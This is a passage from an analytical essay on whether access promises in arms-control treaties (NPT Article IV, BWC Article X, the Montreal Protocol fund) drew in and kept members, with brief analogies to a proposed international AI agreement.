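This is strong evidence that access affected the decision to join. Ministers gave it as their reason in private as well as in public, and the dates fit. The evidence does not really contradict Swango, who wrote about the treaty's negotiation. The United States did not treat nuclear supplies as leverage for the treaty in 1968 but was doing so by 1975.

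The Italian and Japanese cases are weaker evidence for Article IV, because both countries ratified largely to keep supplies they already relied on. In the joining condition used earlier, access therefore worked mostly as *p*, the penalty for staying out. The threat of losing supplies was effective because both countries had nuclear industries and imported their fuel, while a state with no reactors had nothing comparable to lose.

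### Other states that joined, or stayed out

Italy, Japan and South Korea are not typical of the countries that joined the NPT. According to Asterisk, membership grew from 46 to 91 countries by 1975, and nobody has shown that supply threats caused most of that growth. The West German and Dutch parliaments approved the treaty before India's nuclear test, and O'Mahoney finds that American policy did not target either country afterwards.

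Way and Sasikumar (2004) used statistics to study which states ratified the NPT and when. They considered a wide range of economic, security and political motives, including how a threatening environment might interact with a defence pact, and industrial development with high energy needs. The energy variables come closest to a test of Article IV, since states that need nuclear power should join sooner if access attracts them.

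Such a test relies on ratification dates, which cannot show why a state joined. Industrialised states with high energy needs would also find it easiest to build a bomb, so they give up more by joining, and they are the most exposed to a supplier's threats. South Korea's date would be the same whether Park wanted the benefits of Article IV or simply feared losing one Canadian contract.

Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out of the NPT in the 1970s, according to Maddux, Lüscher and colleagues (2019), in *Forum on "Aspects of the Global Nuclear Order in the 1970s"*. Brazil is a strong counterexample to the idea that access required membership. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell it sensitive nuclear technology, mainly for commercial reasons, and kept the deal when the Carter administration pressed it to cancel. Gavin and colleagues describe research by Tatiana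 Coutto that attributes nuclear restraint in Brazil and Argentina to the trust the two rivals built through bilateral arrangements. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after that rapprochement.

### What members received that non-members did not

If Article IV had worked as a members' benefit, suppliers should have favoured NPT members. Matthew Fuhrmann tested this in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), a statistical study of civilian nuclear co-operation agreements. According to O'Mahoney's summary, NPT membership on average either made no difference to whether a state received peaceful nuclear technology or made it less likely to sign an agreement with a supplier. Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, explains nuclear trade by suppliers' strategic interests. It found no significant evidence that oil producers were more likely to receive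 assistance.

O'Mahoney objects that such data may miss the threats that worked. If suppliers tell ten importers to join the NPT or lose their fuel, and all ten join, a statistician looking for non-members that suppliers had punished would find none and might conclude that membership was irrelevant. This is a good objection, and Italy seems to be such a case, but the objection does not account for the sales to Brazil or the offers to Egypt and Israel.

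Members could also expect help from the IAEA, whose technical co-operation programme provides equipment, training and advice. For a country without nuclear power, this is most of what Article IV delivers in practice, and much of it concerns cancer treatment, crops and water. The money comes mainly from a fund for which governments set a yearly target, about €90 million in the early 2020s, but no government is legally required to pay its share. If the agency divided that sum equally among 150 countries, each would get €600,000.

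The programme serves IAEA members, whether or not they have joined the NPT. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, but they belong to the agency and are eligible for its help. The programme therefore gives governments little reason to join the NPT, however useful it is to hospitals.

After 1974, suppliers restricted what states could obtain under Article IV. They agreed on a list of items that would require safeguards, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set voluntary guidelines for sensitive sales. France and West Germany had been offering enrichment or reprocessing technology and looser safeguards to make their reactor deals more attractive. Kissinger worked to bring France into the group although it was outside the NPT, and France eventually gave up such exports. The restrictions stopped some of the most dangerous trade, but they also applied to NPT members,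 including those that had read Article IV as a promise of access to the whole fuel cycle.

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to non-nuclear-weapon states that put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. Hardly any state outside the NPT would accept this condition, so NPT members gained fairly exclusive access to these exports, but only 24 years after the treaty opened for signature.

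The exception for India undid part of that. President George W. Bush announced in 2005 that the United States would seek nuclear co-operation with India. According to NTI's *US Nuclear Cooperation*, Congress changed the law in 2006, and in 2008 the United States concluded the agreement and persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its conditions. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and to admit inspectors to the civilian ones, but it did not have to join the NPT or give up its weapons.

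The deal had some justification, because India was never going to disarm in order to buy reactors, and the deal put more of its facilities under inspection than decades of refusing it nuclear trade had. But it meant that a state could stay out of the NPT, build a bomb and still get the trade that Italy had joined to protect. The critics NTI mentions thought the deal undermined the rules for everyone else.

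No member left the treaty in response, which is consistent with two explanations. Exclusive access may never have been what kept states in, or members may have stayed because leaving would have lost them their own supplies, since few could expect to be treated as generously as India.

### Whether access kept members compliant

Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to measure the treaty's effect on behaviour in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). A simple comparison of members with non-members would be misleading, because states that never wanted a bomb join most readily.

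Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 might want them. In the first group, 76 states join the treaty, and in the second, 4 do. No state in the first group starts a weapons programme, but half of those in the second do, among members and non-members alike. The 80 members then have 2 programmes (2.5%), and the 20 non-members have 8 (40%). The treaty has not changed any state's behaviour, but it appears to reduce the risk by a factor of sixteen.

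Fuhrmann and Lupu allowed for this by using states' records on other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments. They still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But their correction depends on that estimate, which could be wrong for a government that willingly signs treaties on trade and human rights but still wants a bomb.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines whether statistics can settle the question. It cites thirteen quantitative studies with varied results. One difficulty is that the treaty now has 191 parties, so researchers have very few non-members for comparison.

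Even a reliable estimate of the NPT's effect would describe the treaty as a whole, not the effect of civilian nuclear assistance. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* cites two explanations from Fuhrmann and Lupu for how the treaty works. The first is that it reduces uncertainty about what other states are doing, which makes cheating riskier. The second is that domestic politics helps hold governments to their commitments. Neither explanation depends on civilian nuclear assistance. Comparing members that received a lot of civilian help with similar members that received little would be more relevant to Article IV, but it would face the same difficulty, because suppliers choose whom to help.

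Individual cases suggest that access to nuclear technology is not enough to stop a determined government from pursuing weapons. South Korea ratified the treaty to get its Canadian reactors, but its weapons programme continued until December 1976, when American threats and a lack of technical progress led Park to cancel it. North Korea joined in 1985 after the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors. It secretly extracted plutonium and later became the only country to withdraw from the treaty. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member until inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War.

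CSIS notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. But inspection, alliances and the threat of sanctions all contributed to that record, and nobody has isolated the effect of civilian assistance.

### Whether assistance helped states towards a bomb

India is the clearest case of civilian assistance being used to make a nuclear explosive. In 1955 Canada agreed to supply a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the next year the United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water for it. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* describes the design as ideal for producing weapons-grade plutonium, and India used plutonium from this reactor in its 1974 test. The deal predated the IAEA, and the reactor had no international safeguards. The case is a strong argument against careless assistance, but a weaker one against an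 access bargain, which would have required India to accept inspection of its whole nuclear program.

Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), a separate study from his work on suppliers, used data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear co-operation agreements from the second half of the twentieth century. It found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb. The risk was greatest for countries that faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian projects train people and provide materials, which makes a weapon cheaper to build and more tempting when a government feels insecure.

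Matthew Kroenig, in a competing study published the same year, argues that the danger comes from sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment or reprocessing plants, and that ordinary civilian co-operation does not have the same effect. If he is right, suppliers can share freely as long as they withhold a few technologies, whereas Fuhrmann's view implies that most nuclear sharing carries some risk.

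Fuhrmann's result may also have cause and effect reversed. Suppliers do not assign aid at random, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has an obvious reason to ask for reactors and training, so the wish for weapons might lead to the agreements. He controlled for conditions such as military disputes, but he could not control for leaders' private intentions. The number of agreements is also a rough measure of aid, since some led to a working reactor and others to very little.

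In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow report a similar danger in the IAEA's own programme, where states receiving technical co-operation related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is uncomfortable for supporters of Article IV, because the agency that carries out inspections also provided the help. But states choose which projects to request, so the same doubt about cause and effect applies. The finding is also no reason to withhold radiotherapy machines or help with pest control.

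Nicholas Miller, by contrast, found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that such programmes make a country more technically capable of building weapons, but argues that two political effects make proliferation less likely. Foreign intelligence services watch a country with a nuclear industry more closely, and sanctions hurt it more because it could lose the fuel its power stations need.

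The cases of Italy and Japan support the second part of this argument, since the threats of 1975 were effective because both countries depended on imported fuel. The main weakness is that very few countries have built nuclear weapons, so a real but moderate effect might not be statistically significant. Countries with nuclear power also tend to be rich, and many have a powerful ally, either of which could explain their restraint.

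Fuhrmann and Miller may both be largely right, because they measured different things. A research reactor that runs without foreign fuel gives its owner experience and plutonium but leaves the supplier with little leverage. The supplier has a good deal of leverage when a country's power stations need a delivery of enriched uranium every year or two. Supporters of hosted access to AI hope for something like the second arrangement.

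In February 1975 Fred Ikle, head of the American arms control agency, warned President Gerald Ford about the risk of proliferation in nine countries, as quoted by Maddux and colleagues: South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya. He worried that Iran was gaining materials and know-how by buying reactors. Of the nine, only South Africa and Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons, and neither was an NPT member at the time. That counts against a simple link between civilian technology and the bomb, though the outcome is partly due to heavy American pressure on several of the other seven.

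### Iran and the right to enrich

For two decades, the dispute with Iran has tested whether the right in Article IV includes enrichment, but Iran's claim that it does is older. Maddux and colleagues note that in the 1970s Iran, then ruled by the Shah and on good terms with Washington, cited Article IV to claim a right to master the full fuel cycle. The Ford and Carter administrations still tried to keep partner states from building their own enrichment and reprocessing plants, so American resistance predates the Islamic Republic.

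The modern dispute began when Iran's undeclared nuclear work came to light in 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in 2005, and the UN Security Council ordered it to suspend enrichment the following year. Iran replied that the treaty gave it an inalienable right to enrich.

New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* presents the American reading, under which suppliers should withhold assistance from a state that does not fully comply with its safeguards obligations. The treaty's wording leaves room for both this reading and Iran's. Article IV ties the right to peaceful nuclear energy to Articles I and II, which prohibit spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons, but does not mention the safeguards in Article III. Iran could therefore argue that it kept the right despite failing to report its activities. However, that failure was still a breach, and the duty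 to assist is too general to oblige anyone to help a state that inspectors do not trust.

The 2015 nuclear agreement avoided the legal question. It let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67% and keep a small stock, under close inspection, in return for sanctions relief. This access bargain was much more specific than Article IV, and the IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to it when the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, far above the level in ordinary reactor fuel.

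Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) lists further strikes by both countries and Iran's non-compliance among the background to this year's NPT conference. By 1 October 2026 the IAEA had reported Iran to the Security Council, according to a headline that accompanies Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). NPT members still have not agreed on whether they have a right to enrich uranium.

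Other countries' terms have depended largely on what they could get elsewhere. WISE's *Increasing nonproliferation through nuclear trade* reports that in 2009 the United Arab Emirates made a binding promise to the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at home. Washington then decided to seek such promises from other buyers case by case. Vietnam refused to give up what it saw as its rights. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) explained that Vietnam had little reason to agree, because it planned to build its reactors with Russian and Japanese help, and Russia would supply the fuel and take back the spent fuel.

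An AI agreement that promised "peaceful uses" without specifying whether a member may train its own large models would probably lead to the same argument. The MIRI draft avoids this by setting numerical limits.

### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty, but failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told them at the opening that "arms control is dying", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT After New York*.

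Without a final document, the conference adopted no commitments on peaceful uses either. Members last approved a plan by consensus in 2010, and it encouraged more funding for the IAEA's programmes. Article IV and the technical co-operation programme continue as before, so the failure does not reduce members' existing access. But governments that think suppliers have neglected Article IV again left their main forum without a result.

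NTI attributes the repeated failures to deeper strain in the treaty's bargain, and the Swedish academy's account emphasises disarmament. All five recognised nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals. Many other members regard this as a breach of the treaty's spirit, and it gradually weakens the case for those members' own restraint. More reactors or medical equipment would do little to address that complaint.

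## What became of Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention

Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) promises peaceful exchange in biology, but no agency or fund exists to deliver it. The NPT's similar promise of peaceful nuclear technology at least has the IAEA and its technical co-operation fund behind it. BWC members have also never agreed on what would fulfil Article X. *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that without a protocol or an institution, each member interprets for itself what the article covers and what compliance requires.

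The convention has a small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva and a budget of about $2 million a year, judging by a cost comparison in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a series of reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie. The yearly target for the IAEA's technical co-operation fund alone is more than forty times that. In 2011 BWC members set up a database to match requests for help with offers, but some delegations think members underuse it. Richer members run assistance programmes and describe them as carrying out Article X, as Australia did in a 2025 paper on its work in the Indo-Pacific. But they choose the projects and the amounts, and nobody can show that they have done too little.

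### The Australia Group

The longest-running complaint under Article X is about export controls. In 1985, Australia convened a group of exporting governments, now called the Australia Group, to close gaps between their national controls. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had made them partly with ingredients from Western companies. The group added biological items in the early 1990s.

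India's entry in 2018 brought the Australia Group to 42 countries and the European Union. Most are European, and the others include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Argentina and Mexico. China, Russia and Iran are not members. Iran, which was the victim of the Iraqi chemical attacks, is now one of the fiercest critics of such export controls.

The group has no treaty, and its decisions are not legally binding. Members agree on common lists of items, and each then requires export licences for them under its own legislation. The biological lists include dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and equipment such as fermenters with a capacity of 20 litres or more. Listed items can still be exported if the licence is granted.

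Suppose a vaccine company in Kenya orders a 500-litre fermenter from a German manufacturer. German officials examine the buyer and the stated purpose, and if they refuse a licence because they fear the fermenter will end up in a weapons programme, they notify the rest of the group. If the company then tries a Danish manufacturer, Danish officials should consult Germany before approving essentially the same sale. One government's refusal can therefore close off many suppliers. The company might still buy from China, but it could not appeal to any international body.

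### Whether the controls breach Article X

Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, argue that these controls breach Article X. They say every BWC member has already renounced biological weapons and has a right to the "fullest possible exchange" for peaceful purposes, so a self-selected group of suppliers cannot add conditions that the treaty doesn't contain, particularly when the restrictions also hamper the buyer's economic development. They also object that refusing a licence punishes the buyer without the steps the treaty provides for suspected cheating, which are consultation under Article V and a complaint to the UN Security Council under Article VI.

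Australia Group members answer that they license exports to carry out Article III, which bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", including other members of the convention. A government cannot comply with the ban unless it knows what its companies are exporting and to whom, and Article IV requires it to take the necessary measures at home. Article X covers exchange only for peaceful purposes, so someone has to check the purpose. Since 2004, Security Council resolution 1540 has also required all states to control exports of materials related to weapons of mass destruction.

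The exporters have the better argument about licensing in general. A government could hardly prevent forbidden transfers without some system of permission, and the convention does not require it to wait for proof of a weapons programme. But this doesn't justify every refusal. An exporter could cite Article III when its real aim is to protect its own industry or punish a political opponent, and the critics are right that the convention gives the buyer no independent way to check the reason for a refusal.

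Review conferences, which members hold about every five years, have not settled the matter. They have agreed that members should control transfers but should not use Article III to restrict transfers for purposes consistent with the convention. Both sides can accept those statements because their disagreement is about who decides what a transfer is for.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995 members began negotiating a legally binding protocol to give the BWC the inspections it lacked. A group of government experts had already identified 21 possible technical measures and reported in September 1993 that some of them would strengthen the convention.

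Both sides of the export dispute raised it in these talks. By September 1997 the drafts included a section on investigating transfers suspected of violating Article III, according to the UN's *Draft procedural report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997). Non-aligned governments wanted the protocol to also carry out Article X, through a co-operation programme and a way to challenge export refusals. Some also wanted states that joined the protocol to stop applying separate group export controls to one another.

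This demand had a reasonable basis, since a state that lets inspectors into its laboratories gives suppliers a reason to trust it. NPT members that accept safeguards can expect nuclear trade on roughly the same principle. But Western exporters doubted that inspections could provide enough assurance in biology, because organisms reproduce and die and nuclear-style accounting would therefore prove little.

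In July 2001 the United States announced that it could not support the draft protocol and that changes to the text would not help. American officials argued the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. They also feared the protocol would weaken export controls. The talks worked by consensus, so the American refusal stopped them, although several delegations wanted to continue.

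Only one of these American objections, the one about export controls, came from the Article X dispute. The other two would probably have been enough to defeat the draft, since they concerned the inspections themselves. The dispute lengthened the negotiations and gave the United States another reason to reject the draft, but it seems to have been a secondary cause of the collapse.

The draft might have failed even with American support. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who was in Geneva for the last stages, later recalled that members were still far apart on many fundamental issues. The United States ended the talks before Iran, China and other critics of export controls had to decide whether to accept the final compromise, so it is unknown whether they would have given up their demands on Article X to get inspections.

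### The Working Group and its two mechanisms

Members did not discuss verification in detail for more than twenty years after 2001. The Ninth Review Conference revived the subject in 2022 by creating a Working Group to strengthen the convention. According to CBW Events, an agreement to improve the implementation of Article X was key to reaching consensus at the conference. The conference worded its decision cautiously, agreeing "to develop with a view to establishing" an international cooperation and assistance mechanism, as quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). It made a parallel decision on a mechanism to review scientific developments and advise members on them.

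The two mechanisms have become politically linked, and members are unlikely to adopt one without the other. States that worry most about new threats value the scientific advice, while developing countries put more emphasis on assistance. Negotiators have matched their structures, so each would have a large body open to all members and a small one to do most of the work. In the small bodies, up to 20 governments would steer assistance and up to 25 independent experts would report on science.

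The draft report would create a working group open to all members to study compliance and verification for perhaps 20 days a year. Its meetings would cost an estimated $600,000 annually. Creating the group would not establish any inspections, so members would get an assistance mechanism well before they had to accept more intrusive checks.

Much of the argument about assistance has been over money. Some states wanted every member to pay an assessed share, which would make funding more predictable. Opponents pointed out that developing countries would be paying towards their own assistance. Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only voluntary contributions, while South Africa said its financial rules made voluntary payments difficult. The negotiators moved towards a voluntary fund, and India reminded them of this concession in August 2026.

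Donors also wanted some influence. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a proposal to let any member that gave more than 10% of the annual target observe the steering group. Some delegates thought this gave donors too much power, and others thought donors would be reluctant to give without it. Members settled one dispute in February by agreeing on a text about whether recipients should pay part of a project's cost. Many had seen even a small contribution as a barrier for poor countries.

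If members adopt the mechanism, Article X will have a fund and a body to organise how the fund is used. But governments will still decide how much to give, and the fund will not oblige an exporting country to license the sale of a fermenter. Guthrie suggests judging the fund by whether it attracts new money, because otherwise donors would just be sending existing aid through a new channel. He noticed that delegates rarely discussed how to design it to attract new money.

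### Who blocked what

Several governments have used the consensus rule to hold up or weaken measures, for different reasons:

| Date | Government | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | United States | Rejected the draft protocol |
| 2016 and 2022 | Iran | Used the consensus rule to weaken the results of two review conferences considerably |
| December 2024 | Russia | Stopped a plan for a special conference to adopt both mechanisms |
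| 2023 to 2025 | Russia | Prevented substantive annual meetings by objecting to the rules on observers |
| February 2026 | United States | Proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, against wide resistance |
| August 2026 | United States | Objected to text allowing assistance money from donors outside the membership |

In 2024 Russia stopped a plan that would have given developing countries an assistance mechanism without first requiring them to accept inspections. The United States and 38 other countries, most of them Western exporters, then sponsored a paper defending the legal basis for a special conference. So the exporters were not the main obstacle to an Article X mechanism on that occasion.

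American positions have since become less helpful. The United States did not clearly explain its August objection, which affected the European Union. The EU has offered money for BWC work but is not a party to the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the Netherlands warned it was unlikely to contribute separately if the EU could not.

Delegations disagreed over whether any future verification should be limited to Articles I and II, which prohibit biological weapons and require members to destroy them or divert them to peaceful purposes. Some wanted it to cover "all provisions of the Convention", including Article X, so that inspectors or some other body would also assess whether members had shared enough. Others wanted to add only further prohibitions, such as the one on transfers. Verifying Article X would require an agreed standard for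 the "fullest possible exchange", which members have not produced in half a century.

By the end of the August session, members had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, counting text settled in informal meetings. But they can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails, and they left many of the hardest issues until last, including how far future bodies must work by consensus.

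Export controls were still in dispute. On the last day, negotiators agreed on a paragraph about transfer restrictions by recalling what earlier review conferences had said, but they accepted only one of its two sub-paragraphs. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes transfer controls as deeply contested even after the progress in August.

The Working Group's final session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, followed by the annual meeting of members on 14–16 December. Even a complete agreement would need approval by the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Meyer, who now chairs the Working Group, has warned that some measures might otherwise have to wait for the next one in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

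### Claims to AI under Article X

CBW Events' account of the August 2026 session mentions AI both as a danger and as a source of medical progress. Meyer opened the session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The only working paper submitted by the start of the session came from Iran and dealt with attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

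President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the BWC, one "that everyone can trust". American officials held an event on the idea in Geneva that December, but many details remained unresolved. Guthrie doubted that governments would trust a system whose reasoning they could not inspect, and asked whether classified information used in training might leak. Access would matter here too, because a government accused on the basis of such a system would want to examine it.

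A member could plausibly claim access to AI tools under Article X as it stands. The promised exchange includes "scientific and technological information" for the peaceful use of biological agents, and a model trained on viral genomes seems to fit. If a company refused such a model to a public laboratory in Nairobi, Kenya could ask the company's government to facilitate access. That government could reply that releasing the model might help someone build a weapon, the same reason it might give for refusing to license a fermenter. Letting vetted users run the model on a host's computers might partly address both concerns, though Article X does not specify whether such use counts as exchange.

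The draft report is unlikely to settle this. In 2025 several delegates wanted its text to be "technology-agnostic", so that it would not go out of date as science advanced. That is sensible, since the convention has lasted partly because it doesn't list particular technologies. But with such wording, a government seeking AI tools would have to rely on the same general promise that has worked so badly for importers of laboratory equipment.

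### Wide membership despite the complaints

Most countries have joined the convention despite decades of complaints about Article X. It had 189 members by August 2025, after Comoros and Kiribati joined earlier that year, and eight states remained outside.

This is weaker evidence against access promises than it seems. Most countries never wanted biological weapons, and the BWC has no inspections. The burden of joining (*c* in the earlier joining condition) is therefore very low, so a government needs little in return. An agreement that stopped states from training large AI models would restrict something many of them want to do. The BWC also made an access promise, though a vague one, so its membership doesn't show how many states would have joined without one.

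Joining the convention also doesn't mean that a state will take part or comply. Members are supposed to submit yearly returns about relevant laboratories and activities, and a record 117, about 62% of the membership, had done so by early December 2025. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then violated it by running an enormous secret weapons programme. It did not do this because it lacked access to biology, and a more generous Article X would hardly have prevented it.

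### Grievance or pretext

More troublingly, a weak promise may give governments an excuse to resist stronger rules. A state can refuse to discuss new obligations until others honour Article X, and it can keep refusing indefinitely because nobody has defined what honouring it would require. A government that uses this grievance as a tactic may still believe it is justified.

The best evidence of whether a government's grievance is sincere would be its response to a reasonable offer. A serious assistance mechanism should soften sincere opposition, while a government using the grievance as a pretext will probably find another objection. Russia's response suggests a pretext, because the 2024 plan offered an Article X mechanism and Russia stopped it with an interpretation of the Working Group's mandate that the vast majority did not share. CBW Events describes Russia's objections as procedural,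 whereas Iran has long had a position on the substance.

Iran is harder to judge. It faces broad economic sanctions, so its complaint about obstacles to trade has a real basis. But the United States imposed most of those sanctions over other matters, and if Iran made its agreement depend on lifting them, it would be asking for something it really wants but that negotiators on biological weapons cannot deliver. In December 2025 it repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation had supported it, which looks more like delay than bargaining.

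Critics of export controls have also called for verification. China called for a legally binding protocol with effective verification in November 2025, and other critics have rejected voluntary measures because they say only binding ones would work. It was the United States that refused a binding protocol. Still, a government that expects never to have to accept inspectors can safely demand the strongest form of verification to block a modest one. A firm offer of binding inspections would test whether the critics would accept them, but nobody has made one since 2001.

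Licensing records could help show how much harm the controls do. The grievance would look much stronger if Australia Group members had refused many ordinary orders from hospitals and vaccine companies than if they had refused only a few, mostly from buyers with suspicious connections. Outsiders cannot check, because members share notices of refusals with one another in confidence. Importers could publish their own lists of refused orders, including whether they found another supplier. In August, delegates discussing a compromise on trade restrictions questioned how burdensome even voluntary reporting would be.

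Government archives might eventually reveal more, as they did about Italy's and Japan's decisions on the NPT. If a government told its diplomats to accept the deal once the fund was large enough, that would suggest its demands were sincere, whereas instructions to keep Article X unresolved in order to delay inspections would suggest they were not.

India's behaviour partly supports the view that exclusion itself was part of the complaint. India joined the Australia Group after years of criticising such export controls, and in August 2026 it worked with Norway to find a compromise on trade restrictions. But it had other reasons to join, including its wish to enter the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and it still wants any BWC verification to be equal and non-discriminatory.

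Most developing countries are probably sincere in this grievance, and it does not lead them to block anything. The vast majority of delegations broadly support the draft report, and only Iran and Russia had objected to its overall direction in the sessions before August. African members have complained that the procedural disputes prevent discussion of matters they care about. Some delegations have only one person available and cannot follow several negotiations at once, let alone obstruct them.

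Some delegates have privately wondered about using another forum if the talks fail. CBW Events considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice. The Protocol could cover investigations of alleged attacks and the scientific advice they need. It has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would have to balance those measures against assistance. That would make agreement easier for the exporters, but the countries that have waited fifty years for the exchange promised in Article X would lose most of their leverage to obtain it.

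## How other treaties fared with and without benefits for members

The nuclear and biological weapons treaties both contain an access promise, so neither can show how many states would have joined without one. Other agreements differ more in what they offer. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, pays developing members' costs of switching to safer ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) gives members easier trade in chemicals. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) and the two main agreements on missiles offer members little. Security Council Resolution 1540 bound every state, so none had to join. Governments are still arguing over what benefits the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement should offer.

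| Regime | Membership | Cost of restraint | Reserved for members | Penalty for outsiders | Did the states that mattered join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 198 parties | Apparently high in 1987, lower once substitutes appeared | Grants to developing countries | No trade with members in the controlled chemicals | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 parties | High for states with stockpiles, low for most | Freer chemical trade, training | Members may not sell them many listed chemicals | Mostly, but not Egypt, Israel or North Korea |
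| Test-ban treaty | 187 signatures and 178 ratifications by 2025; not in force | High for nuclear powers, almost nil for others | Monitoring data | None | No: nine required states are missing |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 35 members | Lost exports | Consultation, but no promise of technology | None beyond the export limits, which also cover members | Many suppliers did, but not China or North Korea |
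| Hague Code of Conduct | More than 140 states | Very low | Notices of other members' launches | None | No: China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are missing |
| Resolution 1540 | Binds all UN members | New laws and border controls | None | No outsiders | They had no choice |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Not yet open for signature | Sharing pathogen samples and data | Under negotiation | Under negotiation | Unknown |

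Almost every state has joined the two treaties with the clearest benefits for members. This is only limited evidence that benefits attract members, because both treaties also penalise outsiders, and 187 states signed the test-ban treaty, which has no fund and no penalty for staying out.

### How China and India came into the Montreal Protocol

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. Its main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and safe chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year had ten more years than other countries to comply. The protocol also acknowledged that they would need money and technology, but it did not specify who would provide them. This provision was about as vague as Article IV of the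 NPT. Many developing countries regarded it as little more than a promise, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010).

The protocol also allowed members to trade the controlled chemicals only with other members, so a country that imported its CFCs had good reason to join. According to *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000), this was not enough for China and India because they made their own CFCs and could have formed a separate trading bloc with other countries that stayed out. By 1989 Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined.

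China and India used only a small fraction of the world's CFCs at the time, but by one estimate they would use a third by 2008. They could therefore undo much of what the other members achieved, which gave them a strong bargaining position. China proposed that industrialised countries pay for a global fund and provide substitutes free of charge. India pressed for the technology to make the substitutes, because it feared having to give up chemicals it could make and buy replacements from foreign companies.

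In June 1990 the members met in London, strengthened the commitment to transfer technology, and agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's 14-member committee, and a vote passes only with a majority of each group. China joined the protocol soon afterwards. Pfluger writes that India signed a day after China, but DeSombre dates India's entry to 1992. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* counts 17 countries that had acceded since June 1990.

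This is probably the best evidence from any of these treaties that a benefit can bring in the states that matter most. China and India refused to join, said what they wanted in return, and joined after getting much of it. But the trade limits were tightening at the same time. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990, and developing members had to stop exporting to them in 1993. Nobody can tell how long China and India would have stayed out under the full trade limits without a fund. Pfluger considers the payments the dominant factor but concludes that they worked in combination with the threat of sanctions.

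The payments may also have strengthened the trade penalty, because each country they persuaded to join left fewer trading partners for those still outside. In a made-up example using the earlier joining condition, the burden on India is 6, its security gain is 1 and the fund is worth 3. While China is outside, India can trade with it, so the penalty for staying out is only 1. The security gain, fund and penalty total 5, which is less than the burden, so India stays out. If the payments persuade China to join, the penalty rises to 3 and the total to 7, so India joins too.

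A coalition that withheld AI chips from non-members would face the original difficulty with any country that could make its own chips, especially if that country could supply others.

### Whether the payments secured compliance

The fund pays for approved projects, such as converting a refrigerator factory, instead of giving each country a large sum for joining. This arrangement gave members a continuing reason to comply. By early 1999 developed countries had contributed more than $847 million and the committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects.

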